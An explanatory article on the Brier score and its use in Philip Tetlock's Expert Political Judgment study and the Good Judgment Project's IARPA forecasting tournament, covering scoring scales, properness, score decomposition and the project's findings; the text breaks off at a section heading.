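# Brier scores in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment and the Good Judgment Project

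## How a Brier score grades a probability forecast

The Brier score measures how close a set of probability forecasts came to what happened. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for forecasts of rain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began applying this kind of scoring to experts' political predictions in 1984. His study of 284 experts ran for about twenty years and appeared in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. From 2011 to 2015, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, introduced the project's best volunteers to a wide public.

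Tetlock's first problem was that most public predictions are too vague to grade. A pundit who says that something "might happen" can't be proved wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context, and if the event doesn't happen, the pundit can always add that it nearly did or that it still will. Vague words also mislead the people who rely on them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30%, but their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author later recalled expecting readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took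 it as something better.

Stating a forecast as a numerical probability makes clear what the forecaster meant. A single outcome still can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, since the forecast allows for the event either happening or not. But with many forecasts, one can measure how far the probabilities were from the outcomes.

### The formula and its two scales

For each forecast, take the probability given to every possible outcome. Subtract 1 from the probability of the outcome that happened and 0 from the others, square each gap, and add the squares. The score is the average of these sums over all forecasts. In the notation of Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, with n forecasts and r possible outcomes:

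Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who was always certain and right to 2 for one who was always certain and wrong.

The Good Judgment Project used this original version. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, 81 times as large. A forecaster who gives 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 on each, whatever happens. Spreading probability evenly gives a higher, and so worse, score when there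 are more outcomes (0.67 with three), and some of the tournament's questions had as many as five. That is presumably why Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, gives 0.53 rather than 0.50 as the score for doing this on one year's questions.

On yes-or-no questions, many authors count only the squared gap for "yes". Dropping the other square loses no information, because the two are always equal when there are two outcomes, but it halves the score, which then runs from 0 to 1. The 90% forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

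Published figures mix the two scales, sometimes within one publication. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues works through a forecast of 60% that Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria. It writes out both squares for each outcome but gives the possible scores as 0.16 and 0.36, when the squares add up to 0.32 and 0.72. The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues defines the score from 0 to 2 in its main text, but the formula in a note fits the 0-to-1 version. More recently, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. That is 0.172 on the project's scale. A score of 0.25 with no scale given could therefore come from always saying 50%, or it could be a respectable tournament result. The quickest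 way to tell is to find the score the author gives for always saying 50%.

### Why it pays to state what one believes

Brier worried in 1950 that weather forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather. A grade no longer measures what a forecaster knows if the forecaster can improve it by "hedging" or "playing the system", as Brier put it, and his score removes the incentive to do either.

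Take someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she scores 0.18 should it happen and 0.98 should it not, so by her own lights she expects 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. Retreating to 50% gives 0.50. In general, a person who believes p and says f expects a score of

2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)²

The left-hand part depends only on the event. The right-hand part is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

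Some scoring rules that look sensible reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the grade were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring, and lower grades were better. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a grade of 0.42 from forecasting 70% and 0.30 from forecasting 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues show that under such a rule the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, except for someone who believes the chance is exactly 50%.

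The expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so an error of ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the score on average, and an error of thirty points adds 0.18. The direction of the error makes no difference, which can seem wrong when events are rare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses an event with a true chance of 10%. On the 0-to-2 scale, which doubles the paper's figures, a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.20 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.225. Many people would rather have had the 25% warning, but the Brier score rates it worse because 25% is further from 10% than 0% is. A user who cares more about missed disasters than false alarms has to account for that preference separately.

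Properness also holds only on average, so a reasonable forecast can score very badly on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began near 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without incident. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

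The forecaster also has to care about the score itself, and a prize for first place changes the incentives. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains this using his experience of football forecasting contests in the mathematics department at York. Players in second or third place near the end do better to exaggerate their probabilities, because they can only win with some luck. MacKay, who was leading with a few games to go, submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. Any honour for the top of a ranking creates some of this pressure. Places in the Good Judgment Project's elite group were such an honour, though forecasters had less to gain from a late gamble because there were dozens of questions in a year.

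There are infinitely many proper rules. The best-known alternatives to Brier's are the logarithmic and spherical rules, which differ from it mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who said 90% and was wrong loses 2.3 points, one who said 99% loses 4.6, and one who said 100% loses infinitely many. Under Brier's rule, the penalties for the same three mistakes are 1.62, 1.96 and 2. The spherical rule is more lenient still. Mellers and colleagues found that the project's main experimental findings held under all three rules.

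The Brier score also differs from the logarithmic rule when a question has three or more possible outcomes, because it depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over the outcomes that did not happen. MacKay gives an invented example in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gets the worse Brier score, 0.405 against 0.38, despite giving the correct result a higher probability. The logarithmic rule reverses the order. This disagreement cannot occur on yes-or-no questions, which made up most of the tournament.

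### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A single average hides the reasons for it. A method that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Computing miscalibration and discrimination starts with sorting the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, so it is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes it as the score of someone who knows the base rate and repeats it for every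 event. For yes-or-no questions with base rate b, uncertainty equals 2b(1 − b) on the 0-to-2 scale, and the other two averages must also be doubled to fit that scale.

Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. She gives another five a 20% chance, and one happens. In each group, events happened as often as she forecast, so miscalibration is 0. Half of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Each group's frequency differs from the base rate by 0.3, so discrimination is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Her Brier score is therefore 0.50 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.32. Scoring each forecast separately gives the same result, since the eight on the right side score 0.08 each and the two on the wrong side score 1.28 each, for an average of 0.32.

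Other people might have sorted the same ten events in the same way and chosen different numbers, or not sorted them at all:

| Probabilities stated for the two groups | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 50% for everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

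The overconfident forecaster and the timid one know as much as the forecaster in the top row, but each scores 0.08 worse because their probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Brier made a version of this point with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have scored 0.42 at best, by saying 30% every time. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

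The split works well when every question is of one kind, such as rain or no rain. On a mixture of elections, wars and oil prices, it depends partly on how the questions are worded. If we reverse the wording for the five unlikely events among the ten, so that "Will the president leave office?" becomes "Will the president stay?", the forecaster now says 80% ten times and is right eight times. Her score is still 0.32, but the base rate moves to 80%, uncertainty falls to 0.32, and discrimination drops from 0.18 to zero, although her knowledge hasn't changed. Some convention is needed to deal with this, and Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the parts over many possible ways of labelling the outcomes.

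### Why scores from different questions do not compare

Raw Brier scores cannot be compared directly across different sets of questions, because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning, and has no skill beyond knowing the climate, scores 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That is better than the 0.32 of the well-calibrated forecaster above, even though that forecaster was telling likely events from unlikely ones.

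Hoessly's simulations, in which the true probabilities are known, show that flawed forecasts can get better (lower) Brier scores than perfect ones. Predictions of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people in the data had, scored a median of 0.128 (0.064 in the paper, doubled) even after he raised them ten percentage points above the true probabilities. Predictions of smoking, with about 26% smokers, scored 0.336 although they were exactly the true probabilities. This can also happen when the base rates are equal. In another pair of simulations, half of all events happened, but the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0% to 100% in one and bunched towards the middle in the other. Forecasts with random errors of up to twenty percentage points scored 0.358 on the evenly spread events, while perfect forecasts of the bunched events scored 0.400.

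One common fix is to divide a forecaster's score by the score of someone who knows only the base rate. This also changes how much a mistake counts. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the expected score whatever the base rate, but 0.02 is a ninth of the baseline score in the dry town and a twenty-fifth of it in a town where it rains on half of all days. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happened with different frequencies. Forecasters can still be compared fairly on the same questions if there are enough questions to reduce the effect of luck. The Good Judgment Project let volunteers choose which questions to answer, so it judged each person against the others who had answered the same question.

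## Expert Political Judgment: scoring 284 experts

Tetlock's study of experts grew out of a committee on which he, at 30, was by far the most junior member. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) recounts that he listened to renowned specialists on Soviet intentions and American policy contradict one another, and that no counterargument seemed to change their minds. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock recalled that after Mikhail Gorbachev's rise, liberals who had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives who had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent all explained their mistakes away. He therefore decided to score experts' predictions.

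Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic ..." (quoted in Tschoegl and Armstrong, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, 2007). They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and had more than 12 years of experience on average. They made forecasts inside and outside their fields. Many were wary of being graded, so Tetlock promised them anonymity.

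A typical question offered three outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a government that might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another question might be whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, though Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later scored a few 25-year forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

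Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 forecasts, while Tetlock has spoken of 28,000 and, with colleagues in 2014, of about 29,000. The 82,361 figure almost certainly counts the probability of each option separately. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* calls these "probability estimates", and if every question had three options, they would cover 27,454 questions. Some questions had only two options, such as whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidency. The total would be 28,000 questions if about 1,600 had two options, and 29,000 if about 4,600 did. Either total is roughly 100 per expert.

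### What the chimp scores

In the book, Tetlock reported mainly calibration and discrimination, the two parts of the Brier score that depend on the forecaster, rather than a single headline score. He compared the experts on both measures with a "dart-throwing chimp".

The image of the dart is misleading. A forecaster who put 100% on whichever option a dart hit would score 0 a third of the time and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.33. The chimp in the study gives each of the three options one third, so it always scores

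(1/3 − 1)² + (1/3 − 0)² + (1/3 − 0)² = 0.67

It has no discrimination, like the forecaster who always says 50%. Its calibration is perfect if all the options are pooled, since exactly one in three comes true.

An expert can pick the right outcome more often than chance and still score worse than this benchmark. Suppose she always puts 80% on her favourite of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others. She scores 0.06 when the favourite comes true and 1.46 when it doesn't, so she must be right 57% of the time to match the chimp. If she is right half the time, compared with one third by luck, she averages 0.76. If she put 50% on the same favourites and 25% on each of the others, she would average 0.625 and beat the chimp.

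According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's book, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Someone who says 100% on yes-or-no questions and is wrong 27% of the time averages a Brier score of 0.54, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by always saying 50%.

### Experts against rules and models

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists results from the book, scored on a combined measure of accuracy. These are not Brier scores, and higher is better.

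| Forecaster or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolating each case's own trend, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating each case's own trend, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates of the whole period, including the future | 0.00 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates of the recent past, restrictive version | −0.025 |
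| Base rates of the recent past, expansive version | −0.045 |

The experts did slightly better than the chimp and clearly worse than rules that projected the recent trend in each case. Rules that repeated the base rates of the recent past did worse than both the experts and the chimp, so the common summary that "simple rules beat experts" is too broad. A base-rate rule matched the experts only when it used base rates from the forecast period itself, which nobody had when the forecasts were made.

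The statistical models were generalized autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities. On average they explained 47% of the variability in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Explained variability is discrimination divided by uncertainty, so it can be converted to a rough Brier score. If the three outcomes had been equally common and all forecasts perfectly calibrated, 47% would correspond to a score of 0.35 and 20% to 0.53, compared with 0.67 for the chimp.

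Berkeley psychology undergraduates did worse than both the experts and the chimp, but specialists did no better than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and better-known experts did slightly worse. Gardner and Tetlock conclude in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that political knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

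### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock called the two styles fox and hedgehog, labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from a line of ancient Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one favoured theory to many subjects and are quick to call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combine ideas from several sources and doubt grand theories. The labels mark the ends of a continuum, and the two groups overlapped.

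Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. On the measure in the table, the gap between the two groups was 0.04, four times the gap between the average expert and the chimp. The best foxes explained about 20% of the variability in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs.

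Tetlock arrived at this distinction after testing many other traits, and such a search sometimes turns up a pattern by chance. But the result was significant at the 1% level, and LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that it held for both short-term and long-term forecasts and for both specialists and dilettantes.

Part of the explanation is that hedgehogs predicted too much change. They also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock used the odds experts had stated beforehand to calculate how much each outcome should have shifted their beliefs under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. After a wrong forecast, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19%. After a correct one, foxes shifted by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

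Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, thinks this helps explain why hedgehogs stay in business. His clients wanted to know the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one, and they could learn both by talking to several foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one.

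Open-mindedness could also hurt accuracy. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and then asked them for the probabilities of many detailed scenarios leading to each answer. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

### Changing the scores to meet the experts' protests

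In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock predicted that losers would complain that standardized scoring gave no credit to forecasts that were "in some deeper sense right". He rescored the forecasts to see whether such complaints could account for the hedgehogs' poor scores.

One complaint was that some experts had faced harder questions. Adjusting for difficulty raised the scores of both foxes and hedgehogs, so the hedgehogs did not catch up. Extra credit for being right with a forecast of 0% or 100% didn't help them enough either, because so many of their bold forecasts were wrong.

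Other experts said they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to warn of a disaster that never comes than to miss one that does. The ordinary Brier score treats the two errors alike. If a miss matters k times as much as a false alarm, a person who believes p does best by stating

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 3, someone who believes a war has a 20% chance should say 43%. An expert whose forecasts looked too high could therefore claim to have exaggerated for good reason, and a score that penalizes false alarms less tests that claim. None of the corrections Tetlock considered reasonable closed the gap. The hedgehogs included extreme optimists as well as extreme pessimists, so leniency towards warnings could excuse only some of their errors.

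Experts also insisted that they had been almost right. Giving them partial credit for a near miss means scoring the outcome as a number between 0 and 1. If a failed coup counts as 0.3 instead of 0, an 80% forecast of a coup is off by 0.5 instead of 0.8. This adjustment helped the hedgehogs more than the foxes, because the hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but according to LeCompte only implausibly large credits removed the gap between the two groups. The experts also applied the excuse selectively, and hardly any of them suggested that a rival's failed prediction had nearly come true.

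Foxes thus still ranked above hedgehogs after every adjustment short of those implausible credits. The hedgehogs also expected such different futures that only a few of them could turn out to be right, which weakens the further complaint that five years was too short for deep historical trends to show.

### Objections from economists and political scientists

The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2005) that the choice of questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock wrote in his methodological appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took "dumb" to mean questions on which experts already agree, which are the ones they would get right. In a later Econlib post (2007) about his review essay for *Critical Review*, he added that the answer options favoured the chimp. Tetlock had already sorted the possible outcomes into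 sensible ranges, so the chimp could not put a third of its probability on something absurd. As Collins points out, the options did not let anyone forecast GDP growth of a million per cent.

Caplan is right that the narrow margin over the chimp doesn't measure how much experts know in general, because a different set of questions would have produced a different margin. But extrapolation rules and statistical models did better than the experts on the same hard questions, and foxes outscored hedgehogs. Easy questions would have overstated the experts' knowledge. In the 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody needed to be a geopolitical genius to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. They also complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and deny that the study showed experts to be no better than chimps.

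The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita accepted the poor results. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), also published in *Critical Review*, he argued that expertise is an accumulation of facts and that experts' training doesn't teach them how to turn facts into predictions. Tetlock had picked people for their knowledge of a subject when he could have compared methods. Bueno de Mesquita's own method uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out what decision-makers with known aims will do.

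Tetlock had questioned this approach with the example of a *Financial Times* contest in which readers picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone says 0, but the winning answer was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the readers were playing for a prize, and that the likelihood of many ties gave them a reason to avoid the obvious answer. He argued that a better test is how leaders behave when they have a lot to lose, and pointed to hundreds of published predictions. His model did best in a 1994 comparison on European Union decisions, rival models did better in a larger test in 2006, and a newer version of his model then beat those rivals on the 2006 data.

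Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that he might be right, and asked for a contest with a neutral referee and scoring rules fixed in advance. They also wanted a tougher comparison. The model takes its inputs from area experts, and a simple average of those experts' forecasts often beats 80% of them individually, so the model proves little by doing the same. There was little left to dispute on the broader point, since formal models had already come first in Tetlock's own study.

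In the same exchange, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, arguing that their theories are good for conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock doubted this because they knew of no evidence that experts predict policies any better than they predict results. They conceded that the idea is very hard to test because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who was wrong can always say that the condition was never met.

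Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance", a limitation that affects every human score in the book. The experts won nothing for accuracy, and anonymity protected them from embarrassment. Collins suspects that many answered without much thought. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well people can forecast when they try hard, which the IARPA tournament was set up to find out. The weak incentives do less to explain the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, because both groups worked under the same conditions.

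### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock said that on questions about five years ahead, hardly anyone had done appreciably better than random guessing, and those who did had not beaten simple extrapolation. The 2023 paper looks for exceptions among things that change slowly. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

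These are the average scores over the three time spans, doubled from the paper's 0-to-1 scale:

| | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.156 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.152 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.114 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.256 | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.194 |
| Borders: others | 0.256 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.184 |

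All the scores are low because most countries did not change, so they can't be compared with the chimp's 0.67. On the nuclear questions, the specialists had twice the discrimination of the others. They even beat a rule based on how often countries actually went nuclear. On borders, the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Accuracy also fell faster on border questions than on nuclear ones as the forecast horizon lengthened. Each additional year added about 0.010 to the Brier score on borders and 0.004 on nuclear questions. Extending the horizon from 5 years to 25 therefore raised the score by about 0.20 on borders and 0.08 on nuclear questions.

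The evidence for the specialists' advantage is thin. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, by their own description. The paper's statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and time span as separate cases, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

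## The IARPA tournament: how the Good Judgment Project was scored

The IARPA tournament was part of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program to find better ways to combine many people's judgments into one forecast. Five university-based teams competed, each with its own volunteers. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams received about 100 questions a year and sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. IARPA wanted them to beat the unweighted average forecast of a control group by more than 50%.

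The intelligence community chose the questions, so no team could pick ones that suited its methods. Kokotajlo notes that the organizers aimed for questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%. They had to define in advance what would count as the event happening. One question was whether China would have a "significant outbreak" of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, with "significant" defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties.

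The official metric was the Brier score of each team's forecasts, accumulated over days and questions. Each team submitted aggregate forecasts, so no volunteer's score counted directly towards the result. The Good Judgment Project used individual scores internally to give feedback, compare training methods and decide whose forecasts deserved more weight. It won in each of the first two years. IARPA then dropped the other four teams, as Tetlock and Gardner recount in *Superforecasting*.

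### From daily errors to one person's score

Volunteers could change their forecasts until a question closed, and each forecast stayed in force until they replaced it. The project calculated a Brier score for each day, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged the question scores. In the first two years, questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days.

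Suppose a yes-or-no question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. One forecaster says 60% on day 1 and raises it to 90% on day 51. She scores 0.32 on each of the first 50 days and 0.02 on each of the rest, for an average of 0.17. Another forecaster gives no answer until day 91, then says 90%. If only days with an active forecast count, he scores 0.02, a better score than hers, even though she reached the same forecast 40 days earlier.

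Filling in the missing days removes most of his advantage. Suppose the other forecasters in his group averaged 0.40 on each of the first 90 days. He receives that score for those days, so his average is (90 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.02)/100 = 0.36.

The project handled skipped questions in more than one way. On its leader boards, a person who skipped a question received the average score of others in the same experimental condition (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015). Forecasters therefore gained by answering whenever they expected to do better than average. The paper describes this rule for whole questions but does not explain how the leader boards treated the days before a late first answer. In their own analyses, Mellers, Stone and colleagues left out the filled-in scores, because including them would have made forecasters look more alike.

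In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) classified 22 publications in this line of research. By their count, the scores in 19 of them, including the main paper on training and teams, left out the days before a person's first forecast. They list two papers led by Pavel Atanasov (2017 and 2020) and one by Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) as filling in those days with the group's average. Including the 2015 paper is probably a mistake, since it describes averaging only the forecasts a person made. Most of the project's published individual scores therefore favour people who waited for more information. According to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), SAGE, a later system that combined human and machine forecasts, filled in the missing days with the median score of the person's condition.

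Because people chose their own questions, the project also standardized each score by subtracting the average score on the question and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average on the 100-day question was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 0.16, the first forecaster's 0.17 becomes −0.5, half a standard deviation better than average. On an easy question with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a score of 0.06 becomes +0.5, which is worse than average. Among 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years, average standardized scores ranged from −0.57 for the best to 1.32 for the worst.

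### The experiment on training and teams

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to conditions that differed in training and in how people worked together, then compared their scores on 199 questions over the first two years. The first year began with 1,593 people in nine conditions, plus several hundred who traded in prediction markets. Some received no training. Others took a course of about 45 minutes, either in imagining a wider range of futures ("scenario training") or in using base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence ("probability training"). Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25 that shared news and argued about the questions.

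For the second year, which began with 943 people outside the markets, the project kept only the methods that had worked best. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Condition | Year 1, first week | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
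| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Seeing the crowd, no training | 0.42 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Seeing the crowd, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Seeing the crowd, probability training | 0.36 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

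In the first year, teams with probability training scored 20% lower (better) in the first week than untrained people working alone, and 39% lower in the last week. The second-year evidence for training is weaker. Trained teams started slightly worse than untrained teams and finished level with them. Training still improved scores over the whole year, but when Mellers and colleagues examined three periods separately, they found a statistically significant effect only in the middle two weeks. The comparison was somewhat biased against training because some people in the "untrained" group had taken the scenario course the year before.

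Brier scores improved more with the passage of time than with training or teamwork. Even untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 to 0.26 between the first and last weeks of second-year questions. Teams and trained people might therefore have scored better just by answering later or updating more often. But the effects of teamwork and training remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question.

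Probability training and teamwork had modest effects compared with the differences between people. In the 2015 paper, their correlations with standardized Brier scores were −0.17 and −0.30, which correspond to about 3% and 9% of the variation in accuracy.

### What "60% better" means

Accounts of the winning margin vary. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithms beat the control group's simple average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. According to *Superforecasting*, as Kokotajlo quotes it, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rivals including the University of Michigan and MIT by 30% to 70%. The government case study puts the improvement over the control group at about 70%.

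Kokotajlo infers from the published figures that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower. If the control group's average forecast scored 0.40, the project scored 0.16. A rival team that the project beat by 40% would have scored about 0.27, which is about a third lower than the control group's score.

Because the Brier score squares errors, a 60% lower score means the probabilities were less than 60% closer to the outcomes. On yes-or-no questions, a score of 0.40 corresponds to a typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) of 45 percentage points between forecast and outcome. A score of 0.16 corresponds to 28 points, which is 37% smaller.

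Averaging explains why the Good Judgment Project and the control group both did better than most individuals, but it explains none of the project's lead over the control group, whose forecast was already an average. If one person says 50% and another says 90%, and the event happens, they score 0.50 and 0.02, an average of 0.26. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. With squared errors, an average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gain is larger when people disagree more.

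The project's largest single gain came from pushing the average towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. One way to allow for this is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or 84%. If events that the crowd puts at 70% happen 84% of the time, this lowers the expected score from 0.31 to 0.27. Extremizing makes the score worse if the forecasters all relied on the same news story, because their agreement then adds no information. The project's best algorithm also gave more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts.

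Tetlock and colleagues credit the extremizing algorithm with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging, training with about 10%, and teams and prediction markets with roughly another 10%. If these gains multiply, the resulting score is 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53 of the control group's, a 47% improvement. The elite teams, which the project formed from its top 2% of forecasters, presumably account for much of the rest of its lead over the control group. Better recruitment helped against the other universities but can't explain that lead, because the control group came from the project's own volunteers.

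### Did the project beat analysts with classified information?

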